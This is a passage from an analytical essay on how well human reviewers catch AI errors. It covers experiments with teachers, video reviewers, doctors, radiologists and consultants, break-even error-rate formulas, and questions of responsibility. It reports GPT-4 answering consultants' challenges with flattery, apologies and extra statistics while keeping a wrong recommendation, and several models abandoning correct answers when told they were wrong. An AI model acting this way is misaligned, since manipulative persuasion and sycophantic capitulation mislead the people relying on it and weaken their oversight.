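Researchers can also rule out missing knowledge as the reason reviewers miss errors by giving them the information they need. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise in a suitable subject, a list marking each of its five parts as correct or incorrect, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

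For about half of the teachers, four of the five parts were correct, so the fair score was 8 and the proposed 5 was too harsh. For the rest, only one part was correct, so the fair score was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers chose at random whether to tell each teacher that the proposed score came from a colleague or from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own scores.

Goulas and colleagues measured the *grading fairness gap*, the absolute difference between the teacher's score and the fair one. A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who raised it to 7 had a gap of 1.

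When the score was harsh, the average gap was 1.38 points for teachers who thought a colleague had proposed it and 1.58 for those who thought an AI had. The researchers' adjustment for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics raised the difference from 0.20 points, about 14% of the 1.38-point gap, to 0.30 points, or 22%.

When the score was lenient, the average gap from the fair score was 1.93 points under the human label and 1.81 under the AI label. The difference was not statistically significant. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* says teachers corrected lenient mistakes at similar rates whatever the source. That description is reasonable, but teachers who saw a lenient score ended up further from the fair score than those who saw a harsh one.

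Teachers who thought they were correcting a colleague still ended up 1.4 points from the fair score, which they could have worked out by counting the correct parts. That gap is much larger than the effect of the AI label, which has received most of the attention. Some teachers may have thought that certain parts deserved more marks than others, although the effect of the label persisted when the researchers moved the fair score by a point. Others may not have tried very hard, since the reward was a €0.50 donation to charity and no real student's grade was at stake.

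It is less clear why the AI label mattered only for harsh scores. Megalokonomou thinks people take strictness as a sign of competence. Teachers who rated the grader as more able tended to leave more of a harsh error in place. But teachers gave these ratings after choosing a score, and on average they rated the AI as less able than a human colleague, even when it was harsh. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant." An employer therefore can't assume that a reviewer who is sceptical of AI will check it well.

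Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology showed the clearest effect, but the differences between groups are uncertain. Experts can also trust AI too little, as radiologists did in an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026).

### Reviewers who had already scored the work

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in the output of an AI system that scores teaching videos. Twelve university-educated reviewers with teaching experience first watched 12 videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. Then they saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how far they agreed, and could change their own scores. Dong and colleagues had warned them that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them that 26 of its scores were planted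 errors, each at least two points from the AI's original score.

The reviewers disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. They also caught 51% of the scores that were too generous but 40% of those that were too critical, which fits the Greek teachers' deference to harsh AI scores.

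Catching an error rarely led a reviewer to change her own score. Reviewers changed their scores in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases where the AI was right. Leaving a score alone is often the right response, though Dong and colleagues treat the result as a gap between noticing a problem and acting on it. If a reviewer gave a video 4 for pacing and the AI wrongly gave it 1, she should keep her 4. A reviewer who has already made her own judgement can fall back on it even when she fails to notice that the AI is wrong, whereas the marketing manager has no forecast of her own to use instead.

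The 44% figure is only a rough guide to how well experts spot AI errors. A single researcher set the correct scores after reading the AI's comments, and the reviewers often disagreed with one another before they saw the AI's scores. Some of the misses may therefore have been reasonable differences of opinion.

Lack of specialist knowledge explains few of the misses, because Dong and colleagues excluded planted errors that a reviewer couldn't verify from the video alone. Knowledge mattered much more for an error they hadn't planted. A biology video wrongly placed DNA copying in the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. DNA is copied before meiosis starts. The AI detected the error, but all 12 reviewers, who were experts on teaching but mostly, it seems, not on meiosis, had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One reviewer commented on lacking the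 knowledge to judge it.

### Doctors and a false label

A reviewer can also learn that an AI is wrong by watching what happens when people act on its output. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors do this. In the first of two experiments, 105 doctors imagined treating 60 patients for an invented disease with an invented drug. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

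The classification had no bearing on how well the drug worked, since in both groups 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. But the doctors treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others, and afterwards rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

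The false label looked true because the doctors treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients (89%) than of the others (56%). Patients had a 70% chance of recovery with treatment and a 20% chance without it, so the expected recovery rate was about 65% in the first group and about 48% in the second. A doctor who noticed only that more patients in the first group got better would conclude that the AI was right. To find the mistake, she would have to compare treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other.

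In the second experiment, with 118 other doctors, the drug had no effect. Seventy per cent of patients recovered with or without it, so treating one group more often could not create a false difference in recovery. Yet the doctors rated the drug at 67.6 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 47.2 for the rest, when the correct rating for both was zero. They noticed neither that the labels were wrong nor that the drug was useless.

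*The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025) had already found the same thing among people who were not doctors. Its 99 participants, recruited online, treated the same kind of imaginary patients and also rated a drug as more effective for the group with the favourable label. The comparison with doctors is rough, because the earlier study did not attribute the labels to AI and gave some participants a tight budget. But participants with plenty of money treated both groups at similar rates, while the doctors did not, so there is no sign that medical training helped.

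The doctors' medical expertise had little chance to help, because the disease was invented. The task tested whether they would draw the right conclusion from a series of outcomes, a skill used more in medical research than in ordinary practice. Hospitals also train doctors to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and the participants may have assumed that somebody had already validated this one. That could justify treating the patients as the AI suggested, but it is a weaker excuse for the ratings, which the doctors gave after seeing 60 results.

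### Arguing with the AI

Experts often check a colleague's work by questioning it. *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, by Walsh, describes 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who tried this with GPT-4 while working on a business case about a clothing company's brands. Researchers analysed all 4,339 of their prompts. When a consultant questioned the model's recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If the consultant persisted, its replies included apologies, flattery and promises to be thorough, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, the replies used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical argument and friendly reassurance.

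A consultant could therefore finish her check with more reasons to believe a wrong answer than she had at the start. However, a catalogue of the model's replies doesn't show how many people they convinced. Stephen Downes, who writes about educational technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and doubts that the case has a correct answer. His objection about the model's age is sound, and GPT-4's behaviour is now mainly of historical interest. His doubt about the answer is weaker, because most consultants who worked without AI on the firm's earlier clothing case chose the same brand.

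Several newer models have had the opposite fault and abandoned correct answers when challenged. *Certainty robustness* (2026) tested how models responded when told "You are wrong!" after answering a question. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 93 of its 131 correct answers and corrected only 11 wrong ones, which left it with 49 correct answers. GPT-5.2 fell from 133 correct answers to 114, while Gemini 3 Pro fell only from 169 to 166. An analyst who challenged Sonnet 4.5 about a sound forecast might well have caused it to switch to a bad one.

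A model's tone doesn't reveal much either. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models in 2,310 scripted conversations each. The models praised, apologised to or otherwise sided with the user in 85% of their replies, but kept their original claim in 65%. They also kept it in most of the replies that contained an apology. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim least often, in 0.8% of replies, and a small DeepSeek model did so most often, in 40%. These figures cover both right and wrong answers, so a low rate could mean that a model is well informed or that it keeps its claims even when they are wrong.

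Models also change quickly. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) repeated a set of challenges from October 2025 and found that some newer models resisted challenges that earlier ones had given in to. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) found that GPT-5 was mostly neither too ready nor too reluctant to change its answers, but in one scenario, on its lowest reasoning setting, it stubbornly kept most of them. An expert who has learned how one model behaves under questioning can't assume the next will behave the same way.

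A model can still be very persuasive when instructed to be. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* tested language models that were told to argue for particular answers to science and logic questions. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong every time persuaded people 48% of the time. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, this fell to 21%, compared with 67% for a model that had always been right. The participants in the first two experiments were psychology students, so specialists might resist better. But the result suggests that a reviewer would do better to look for an independent answer than to keep arguing with the model.

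### Losing the skill to check

Even a good reviewer may get worse if she relies on AI for the work she is supposed to judge. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Sánchez reports a study in which doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% after its use became routine.

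The study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. Sánchez treats the fall as a reason for further research, not as an established effect. The study also measured how well doctors found growths themselves, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes, but the two skills overlap because a doctor has to see a growth to correct an AI that missed it. In a randomised trial in the same review, the detection rate rose from 40.4% to 54.8% with AI switched on.

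Beginners, by contrast, risk never acquiring the skill. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices inspected software requirements, the written descriptions of what a program should do, for problems such as vague wording. Each did one round with ChatGPT and one without. With ChatGPT, they found fewer problems and were not significantly faster. They generally improved from the first round to the second, but those who used ChatGPT first improved less.

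One short experiment can't show whether they would have caught up after a month. If the effect lasts, however, a company could run out of competent reviewers without noticing. Its current analysts learned statistics by building forecasts. If new analysts mostly approve forecasts built by AI, the company may still have analysts in ten years, but fewer who can tell when a method doesn't suit the data.

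### How much a better-qualified reviewer would fix

The two direct comparisons give a rough estimate of how many failures come from missing expertise. The least experienced radiologists failed on 80.2% of the wrong suggestions and the most experienced on 54.5%, so inexperience accounted for about a third of the least experienced group's failures. In the coding experiment, beginners failed on 83% of silent errors and advanced programmers on 43%, so lack of skill accounted for about half of the beginners' failures. Missing expertise would probably account for a larger share if the novices had no training at all, as with a patient reading her own scan.

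Some of the remaining failures involved errors that are hard for anyone to catch. But the Greek teachers had all the information they needed and still left much of the error uncorrected, and the video reviewers missed most of the planted errors that they could have checked by watching. More knowledge would not have helped either group much. Inattention, misplaced trust and lack of effort are likelier explanations, although these experiments don't show how much each contributed.

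Whether expertise or care matters more also depends on the error. A reviewer who didn't know when cells copy their DNA couldn't have caught the mistake, however careful they were, and the manager couldn't catch an unsuitable forecasting method either. Her company needs a different reviewer for these errors. Care would be enough to catch fabricated sources, since lawyers who file invented cases know how to look up a case.

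## When a review makes the result better or worse

The critics' fourth premise is that a non-expert's check misses the errors that matter. Defenders answer that catching some errors is better than catching none. But reviewers also change correct output. In the example year, the marketing manager caught one of the four wrong forecasts and rejected two of the sixteen correct ones. Suppose she replaced all three with her own estimates, fixing the wrong forecast but spoiling the two correct ones. The company would have five wrong forecasts instead of four, and it would also have paid for her time.

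### The break-even error rate

Let e be the AI's error rate, h the reviewer's catch rate and f her false-alarm rate. A flagged output can still end up right or wrong, so let c be the chance that a flagged wrong output ends up right, and s the chance that a flagged correct output ends up wrong.

A share e of the outputs start out wrong. Review fixes a fraction hc of these and leaves e(1 − hc). The other 1 − e start out right, and review spoils a fraction fs of them. The error rate after review is therefore:

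e(1 − hc) + (1 − e)fs

Review helps if it removes more errors than it adds, that is, if ehc is greater than (1 − e)fs. Setting the two equal and solving for e gives the *break-even error rate*, the AI error rate below which this reviewer's changes do more harm than good:

fs ÷ (hc + fs)

For the manager, this is 0.125 ÷ (0.25 + 0.125), or one third. Her AI was wrong only a fifth of the time, so her changes made the results worse overall.

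A better reviewer has a lower break-even rate. The teaching-video reviewers studied by Dong and colleagues caught 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct scores. If every flag on a wrong output fixes it and every flag on a correct output spoils it, so that c and s are both 1, the break-even rate is 0.10 ÷ 0.54, or about 18.5%. Reviewers like these would cut a 30% error rate to 23.8%, but they would raise a 5% error rate to 12.3%. At a 5% error rate, 50 of every 1,000 outputs start out wrong, and the reviewers fix 22 of them. They also spoil 95 of the 950 correct outputs, which leaves 28 + 95 = 123 errors.

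When an AI is wrong 5% of the time, it produces 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. To improve the results, a reviewer who always acts on her flags must be more than 19 times as likely to flag a wrong output as a correct one. At a 1% error rate, she must be more than 99 times as likely. The video reviewers were 4.4 times as likely to flag a wrong output as a correct one.

Setting c to 1 is optimistic, because people who sense that an answer is wrong often can't supply the right one. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people followed 61% of an AI model's wrong suggestions on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Those who rejected a wrong suggestion still answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. These questions were hard, but a sales forecast is also hard to judge for someone who doesn't know statistics. If c were 0.29 and nothing else changed,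 the break-even rate would rise from 18.5% to about 44%.

The same arithmetic explains why participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment did slightly worse than the chatbot they were checking. With a catch rate of 37.5% and a false-alarm rate of about 18%, they would have broken even if the chatbot had been wrong about 32% of the time, but it was wrong only 25% of the time.

Some checks have a much lower break-even rate. If a tenant looks up the court decisions in an AI's letter, she might find 95% of the invented ones and wrongly reject 1% of the real ones, perhaps because she mistyped a name. Her break-even rate would be about 1%, so the check is worth making even with a very good AI. Each kind of error needs its own calculation, because the same tenant may be very bad at noticing that a real decision no longer applies.

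### When the reviewer only flags

The harm in these examples comes from s. If the manager may only flag a forecast, and an analyst then decides whether to change it, most of the manager's false alarms will do no damage. The table compares the two arrangements for a reviewer with a 44% catch rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, assuming that the analyst always decides correctly.

| AI error rate | After review, if the reviewer changes what she flags | After review, if an analyst decides |
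|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.5% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 12.3% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 14.6% | 5.6% |
| 20% | 19.2% | 11.2% |
| 30% | 23.8% | 16.8% |

Analysts make mistakes too, but a few mistakes don't remove the advantage. Even if the analyst made wrong changes to one in twenty of the correct forecasts she received, the break-even rate would be only about 1.1%.

The case for mandates is strongest under this arrangement, because a poor reviewer who cannot do much harm is better than no reviewer. It does need an analyst with some time. If 5% of forecasts are wrong, the manager would flag 117 of every 1,000, of which 22 would be wrong. The analyst would have to examine only those 117, and four in five would turn out to be fine. The company would also have to remember that the manager had approved 28 wrong forecasts.

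### What errors and checking cost

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they rarely are. Let L be the loss from a wrong output that nobody catches, M the loss from spoiling a correct one, and t the cost of the reviewer's time for each output. Review is then worth having if:

ehcL > (1 − e)fsM + t

Suppose the AI is wrong 5% of the time and the video reviewers' rates apply, with c and s at 1. If we ignore the reviewer's time, review is worthwhile when a missed error costs more than about 4.3 times as much as a spoiled output. If spoiling a forecast costs the company $500 and half an hour of the manager's time costs $20, her review is worthwhile only when a missed error costs more than about $3,070. An error that left a warehouse full of unsold televisions would cost far more than that, but a slightly wrong figure in an internal newsletter would not.

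The legal formula mentioned earlier, which subtracts the cost of verification from AI's efficiency gains, counts the same time. Yuvaraj (2025), in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, adds that this cost and the gains grow together, so AI's net value for research, drafting and document review is often negligible. He calls this the verification-value paradox. He reasons that lawyers must stand behind everything they produce, and that the more they trust AI, the more its mistakes harm their clients and the more important checking becomes.

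Yuvaraj presents the paradox as a hypothesis and doesn't measure how long checking takes. In Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a legal practitioner complains about this and adds that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports. A decent first draft can save time even after careful editing. A commenter under the article replies that invented cases are a special burden because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist, which rarely happens with a textbook citation.

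The practitioner is right that checking need not take as much time as the AI saves. If a contract takes six hours to draft by hand, and an AI draft takes two hours to check, the lawyer saves nearly four hours. A faster AI would not make the checking take longer. The paradox is more convincing when checking means redoing the job, as in research where the lawyer has to make sure that no important case is missing. The comparison can also mislead when the checker isn't an expert. The manager's check may take only ten minutes because she doesn't know what else to look at, so it seems to save time, but the business pays later for unsold stock.

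Karen Feigh, who studies how people work with automated systems, describes other difficulties with checking in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026). A writer usually knows when a draft is finished, but a checker has no obvious point at which to stop, because the checker doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. A checker who finds an error has to correct it and check again. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake the more work the fix required, which lowers c in the formula. Checking is also discouraging, since hours of it may show only that nothing was wrong.

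Feigh mentions a randomised trial in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The trial dates from 2025, and coding tools have improved greatly since, so the 19% figure doesn't show how AI affects developers' speed now. Developers may still misjudge that effect, however. Feigh says that the studies do not establish a universal "tax" on AI work.

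### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

So far the catch rate has stayed the same while the AI improved. Experiments on *visual search*, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, suggest that it may fall as errors become rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that when the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, people missed 30% of the targets, up from 7%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that even trained radiologists and American airport security officers are prone to missing more targets when targets are rare.

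*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found no reliable change in people's ability to tell targets from harmless objects, but a large change in how much evidence they wanted before reporting a target. The smaller studies found bigger shifts, which may mean that journals favoured striking results and that the true effect is smaller.

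A person who demands more evidence before reporting a target misses more targets but raises fewer false alarms. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research on baggage screening that shows both effects. When targets are rare, people also look at fewer objects in each image and decide sooner that nothing is there.

Discussions of rare errors often overlook the effect of fewer false alarms. Suppose that rarity lowers a reviewer's catch rate from 44% to 26% and her false-alarm rate from 10% to 4%, which is roughly what would happen if she raised her threshold for flagging and her ability stayed the same. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time and she changes whatever she flags, the error rate after review is 7.5% instead of 12.3%, because she changes fewer correct outputs. If an analyst decides the flagged cases instead, and decides them correctly,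 the error rate rises from 2.8% to 3.7%. Rarity therefore does the most harm in the arrangement where review was working well.

People reading forecasts or legal letters may not behave like people searching images. Caruso and colleagues found a stronger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and office workers seldom get that feedback. In some experiments, people who sorted items into categories without feedback did the reverse and widened the rare category. A manager who had not seen a bad forecast for months might then start to find fault with good ones.

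Adding reviewers may not help either. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment on image labelling, pooling several people's judgements usually reduced both misses and false alarms. But it did not reduce misses when only 10% of the images contained the target, because the typical person missed more than half of those images, and a majority vote among such people usually misses them too.

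Rowe argues that as mistakes become rarer, people also become less willing to check. On his account, universities that tell students to verify everything tacitly hope that students will keep finding mistakes and learn to distrust AI. This worked when the mistakes were frequent and crude. Now students check, find nothing and get no sign that the effort mattered. Rowe calls the instruction "an extinction schedule" because psychologists weaken a habit in much the same way, by no longer rewarding it. He would rather teach students to recognise which claims they can check independently and which they can only accept on the strength of the source.

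In an experiment that fits Rowe's prediction, 181 professional recruiters judged 44 job applications for mathematical ability with help from AI of varying quality. Recruiters with high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI, according to the writer Ethan Mollick, whom Collins (2024) quotes in *Human-AI collaboration*.

Paying people to stay alert also gets harder as AI becomes more accurate. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a worker who can either submit an AI's answer untouched or make an effort to check it. Her employer pays her for each correct answer. Checking can earn her more on one answer in five if the AI is wrong 20% of the time, but on only one in 100 if it is wrong 1% of the time. To keep her checking as hard as before, the employer would have to pay about twenty times as much per correct answer.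 Yin and colleagues prove that every payment based only on accuracy has this problem, since the required pay grows without limit as AI errors disappear. Their model assumes that the worker cares only about money and effort. It also assumes that she never changes a correct answer to a wrong one, so it leaves out the harm that the break-even rate measures.

Checkers may also lose more of their skill as AI improves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces this idea to 1983 research on automation. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a version of it, assuming that people learn by dealing with the AI's failures and forget when the AI does the work. If they learn and forget at the same speed, they must work on 83% of cases themselves to keep their skill when the AI fails 20% of the time, and 98% when it fails 2% of the time. These figures come from the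 model's assumptions, not from measurements. The pattern would disappear if checking a correct answer taught people as much as diagnosing a wrong one.

### Experiments on people and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

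The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but was 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One research team ran the same experiment on different tasks. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When it was identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it.

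This weakens the case for a mandate that covers non-experts, since the AI will often be better at the task than they are. But the experiments predate nearly every AI system in use today, and their results varied widely. About 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. In the roughly 10% that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could have been due to chance. A manager editing a campaign brief is doing something closer to this second kind of task.

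Agarwal and colleagues ran a more detailed test in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists served as the correct answer. The AI's estimates were closer to that answer than those of 78% of the radiologists, although the AI was given only the X-ray.

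Giving the radiologists the AI's estimates did not improve their accuracy on average, but giving them the clinical history did. Their own estimates did move towards the AI's. The AI's estimates improved accuracy when they strongly indicated that a disease was absent and reduced it when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own opinion, and they treated it as an independent second opinion even though both opinions were based largely on the same image.

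They then calculated who should decide each case, sorting cases by the AI's estimate. They counted $10 for a radiologist's time and treated a false alarm as about half as costly as a missed diagnosis. For cloudy patches in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case alone if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. Even if a missed diagnosis is extremely costly, radiologists should take part in only about half of the cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's estimate.

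If radiologists combined the two sources correctly, many more patients would benefit from having both. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019 that gave only probabilities, and Agarwal and colleagues say it is an open question whether their conclusion extends to generative AI. The radiologists trusted their AI too little, while most of the people in the chatbot experiments trusted theirs too much, so a company could not assume that its reviewers would make the same mistakes. But a rule that a person must review every AI output rests on the assumption that the two together will do better than either alone. The radiologists' results show that this may not happen even when the reviewer is an expert with useful extra information.

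### Where one error is a disaster

Defenders of review can reply that average accuracy is the wrong target. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, organisations want a person involved because modern AI fails rarely but unpredictably, and its failures can be expensive or dangerous. An AI that suggests drug doses and makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 prescriptions is 99.9% accurate, but a hospital would still be reckless to let it work alone.

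The cost formula supports this reply. Suppose a reviewer catches 44% of the dangerous doses and queries 10% of the safe ones, and each query means a ten-minute call to a pharmacist. In 100,000 prescriptions she stops 44 dangerous doses and makes 9,990 needless calls. That is about 227 needless calls, or 38 hours of work, for each dangerous dose stopped. Most people would accept that much work to prevent a serious overdose. Her break-even error rate hardly matters here, because a needless call delays a correct prescription but doesn't change it.

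*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) makes a similar case for imperfect layers of safety. If a person notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%, and their misses are independent, both miss only 6% (0.2 × 0.3). The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a person who has seen the AI's all-clear may look less carefully. If she then notices only 40% of the hazards the AI missed, the pair misses 18% (0.3 × 0.6), hardly better than the 20% she would miss without the AI.

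A low error rate can also be misleading when use is growing, because the total number of errors can still rise. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that reviews applications. If AI triples the number of applications and better screening halves the error rate, the agency approves 50% more harmful ones.

Preventing a catastrophe can justify some reviews that a simple count of errors would reject. But this depends on how likely the reviewer is to catch the catastrophic error, which can be very different from her average catch rate. A hospital clerk who cannot read Vietnamese may be excellent at spotting a wrong date in a translated consent form. But if the English tells patients to stop taking a blood thinner before surgery and the translation tells them to keep taking it, her chance of noticing is close to zero. The expected benefit of having her check for that error is then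 also close to zero, even after accounting for the harm of a death.

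## Responsibility for errors the checker could not find

The hospital clerk will almost certainly miss a reversed instruction about blood thinners in a Vietnamese consent form, but the hospital might still want her signature on it. The critics' fifth premise is that a rule whose check fails should be changed. Defenders reply that such a rule is meant both to find errors and to establish who is responsible for the ones nobody finds.

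### The case for a named person

A person who must answer for an AI's work has a reason to check it carefully and a reason not to use AI at all. The second reason can do some good even when her check is worthless. Suppose the marketing manager cannot catch any bad forecasts, 5% of the AI's forecasts are wrong, and each wrong one loses the company $50,000 on unsold televisions. The expected loss is $2,500 per forecast. If the AI saves $500 of an analyst's time, and the analyst's forecast would be sound, a manager who had to pay for the losses would wait for the analyst. If a wrong forecast cost only $4,000, the expected loss would be $200 and she would use the AI. In both cases she makes the better choice for the company, even though she cannot judge the forecasts.

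But the employee has to know roughly how often the AI is wrong, and she has to share in the savings as well as the losses. An employee who could lose her job over a bad forecast, but gets no credit for a quick one, will avoid AI even where the company would gain from it.

Victims also need someone to hold responsible. A patient cannot sue a chatbot, and if the hospital, the software company and the clerk can all blame one another, she may get neither compensation nor an explanation. Herbert Post, a vice president of the safety-equipment supplier TRADESAFE, wants a named person to sign off on every emergency instruction. He says in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Human Resources Director, 2026) that otherwise "the AI got it wrong" becomes the default answer.

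Professionals already sign for work that other people did. A senior engineer signs a junior's drawings, and a law partner signs a brief that an associate wrote. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware judge who found that three lawyers had broken the same conduct rules over a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The third, the local lawyer on the case, took responsibility for the filing even though he had received it at the last minute and had little time to check it.

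The comparison with professionals is imperfect, however, because the manager could not have made the forecast. An engineer who signs a drawing could usually have made it herself, and she may have trained the junior who did.

### Whether a duty requires the ability to fulfil it

Critics can appeal to the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers usually trace to Kant. The argument has five steps when applied to the manager.

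1. A person has a duty to do something only if she can do it.
2. The manager cannot find a fault in the forecasting method, however carefully she reads.
3. She therefore has no duty to find it.
4. Nobody should blame a person for failing to do what she had no duty to do.
5. A rule that blames her for missing the fault is therefore unfair.

Defenders reply that the manager's duty is to check the forecast or not use it, and she can always choose not to use it. If a driver with very poor eyesight hits a cyclist he couldn't see, we blame him for driving rather than for failing to see the cyclist. In the same way, the manager's mistake was to circulate a forecast she couldn't judge.

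This is a good reply when people can realistically refuse to use AI. It is weaker if the sales director wants a forecast by Friday and the analysts are busy, or if a litigant cannot afford any other help. The manager also has to realise that she can't judge the forecast, and nobody tests her ability to do so as an eye test checks a driver's sight. In the experiments with film questions, people given an AI answer almost stopped admitting that they didn't know.

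Her company's policy makes this harder, because an instruction to verify a forecast before circulating it implies that she can. The Canadian guide and the UNESCO flowchart tell people not to use AI for what they can't check, but her company's policy does not. An employer who means "don't use AI for statistics" should write that and accept that some work will take longer.

The fourth step is about blame, and compensation can follow different rules. Under *strict liability*, a person pays for harm even if she took every precaution. The owner of an escaped tiger may have to compensate the people it injures, even if its cage was sound. Defenders could accept the whole argument and still want somebody to pay. But if payment doesn't depend on fault, there is no special reason to demand it from the person who signed. The manager's company profits from quick forecasts and can absorb the cost of a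 bad one much more easily than she can.

### Responsibility without control

In 1985 David Woods, who studied how people work with machines, described a *double bind* in systems that diagnose a problem and recommend a solution. The person supplies the data and then accepts or rejects the machine's answer. She is responsible for the decision but lacks real authority over it, because she has little means of working out a better answer. Woods warned that people might respond by rejecting whatever the machine recommended, or by never overriding it because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. The manager has a similar incentive to accept the forecast. If she rejects one that turns out to be right, she will have to explain why without a statistical reason to give.

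The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for cases in which a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. This protects the system and the organisations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice in flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the plane. Elish argues that accounts of the crash focused on the pilots' errors and gave too little weight to the automation that had left them unprepared.

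The pilots did make serious errors, so being the nearest person to a failure does not by itself excuse someone. How far the idea applies depends on how much control the person had. It applies to the manager if the forecasting method was unsuitable, but not if she failed to notice that the AI had the wrong dates for her own promotion.

Ben Green (2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise the use of flawed algorithms. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies ask of them. An agency can still answer doubts about an algorithm by promising that a person will catch its mistakes. Green would make agencies show that the oversight works before they adopt a system. A defender of the rules could reply that some agencies would otherwise use the same algorithm with no oversight. Green's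 evidence covers policies and how well people oversee algorithms, so it doesn't establish what agencies would do without the rules.

TRADESAFE's survey of 514 American workers in manufacturing, construction and similar industries suggests that reviewing an AI draft shifts blame away from a company's leadership and safety department. Each respondent considered a safety procedure with a mistake in it and was randomly told that a person had written it, that AI had drafted it and somebody had reviewed it, or that AI had drafted it and nobody had reviewed it. When the unreviewed AI draft led to a serious injury, 56% blamed leadership or the safety department, and 9% blamed the employee who handled the document. When somebody had reviewed the AI draft, 39% blamed leadership or the safety department, compared with 49% when a person had written the procedure.

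The review therefore took some of the blame off the people in charge, even though it had failed to catch the mistake. This fits Green's worry, and it is also reasonable, since leaders who arrange a review have done more than those who don't. Among company leaders, 74% said AI-drafted safety documents at their workplace got an independent review, compared with 23% of safety professionals. Leaders may therefore be reassured by reviews that aren't happening. TRADESAFE sells safety equipment and has an interest in the subject, and a survey can't settle who deserves blame. Still, these workers did not automatically blame the nearest employee.

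### Invented cases in court

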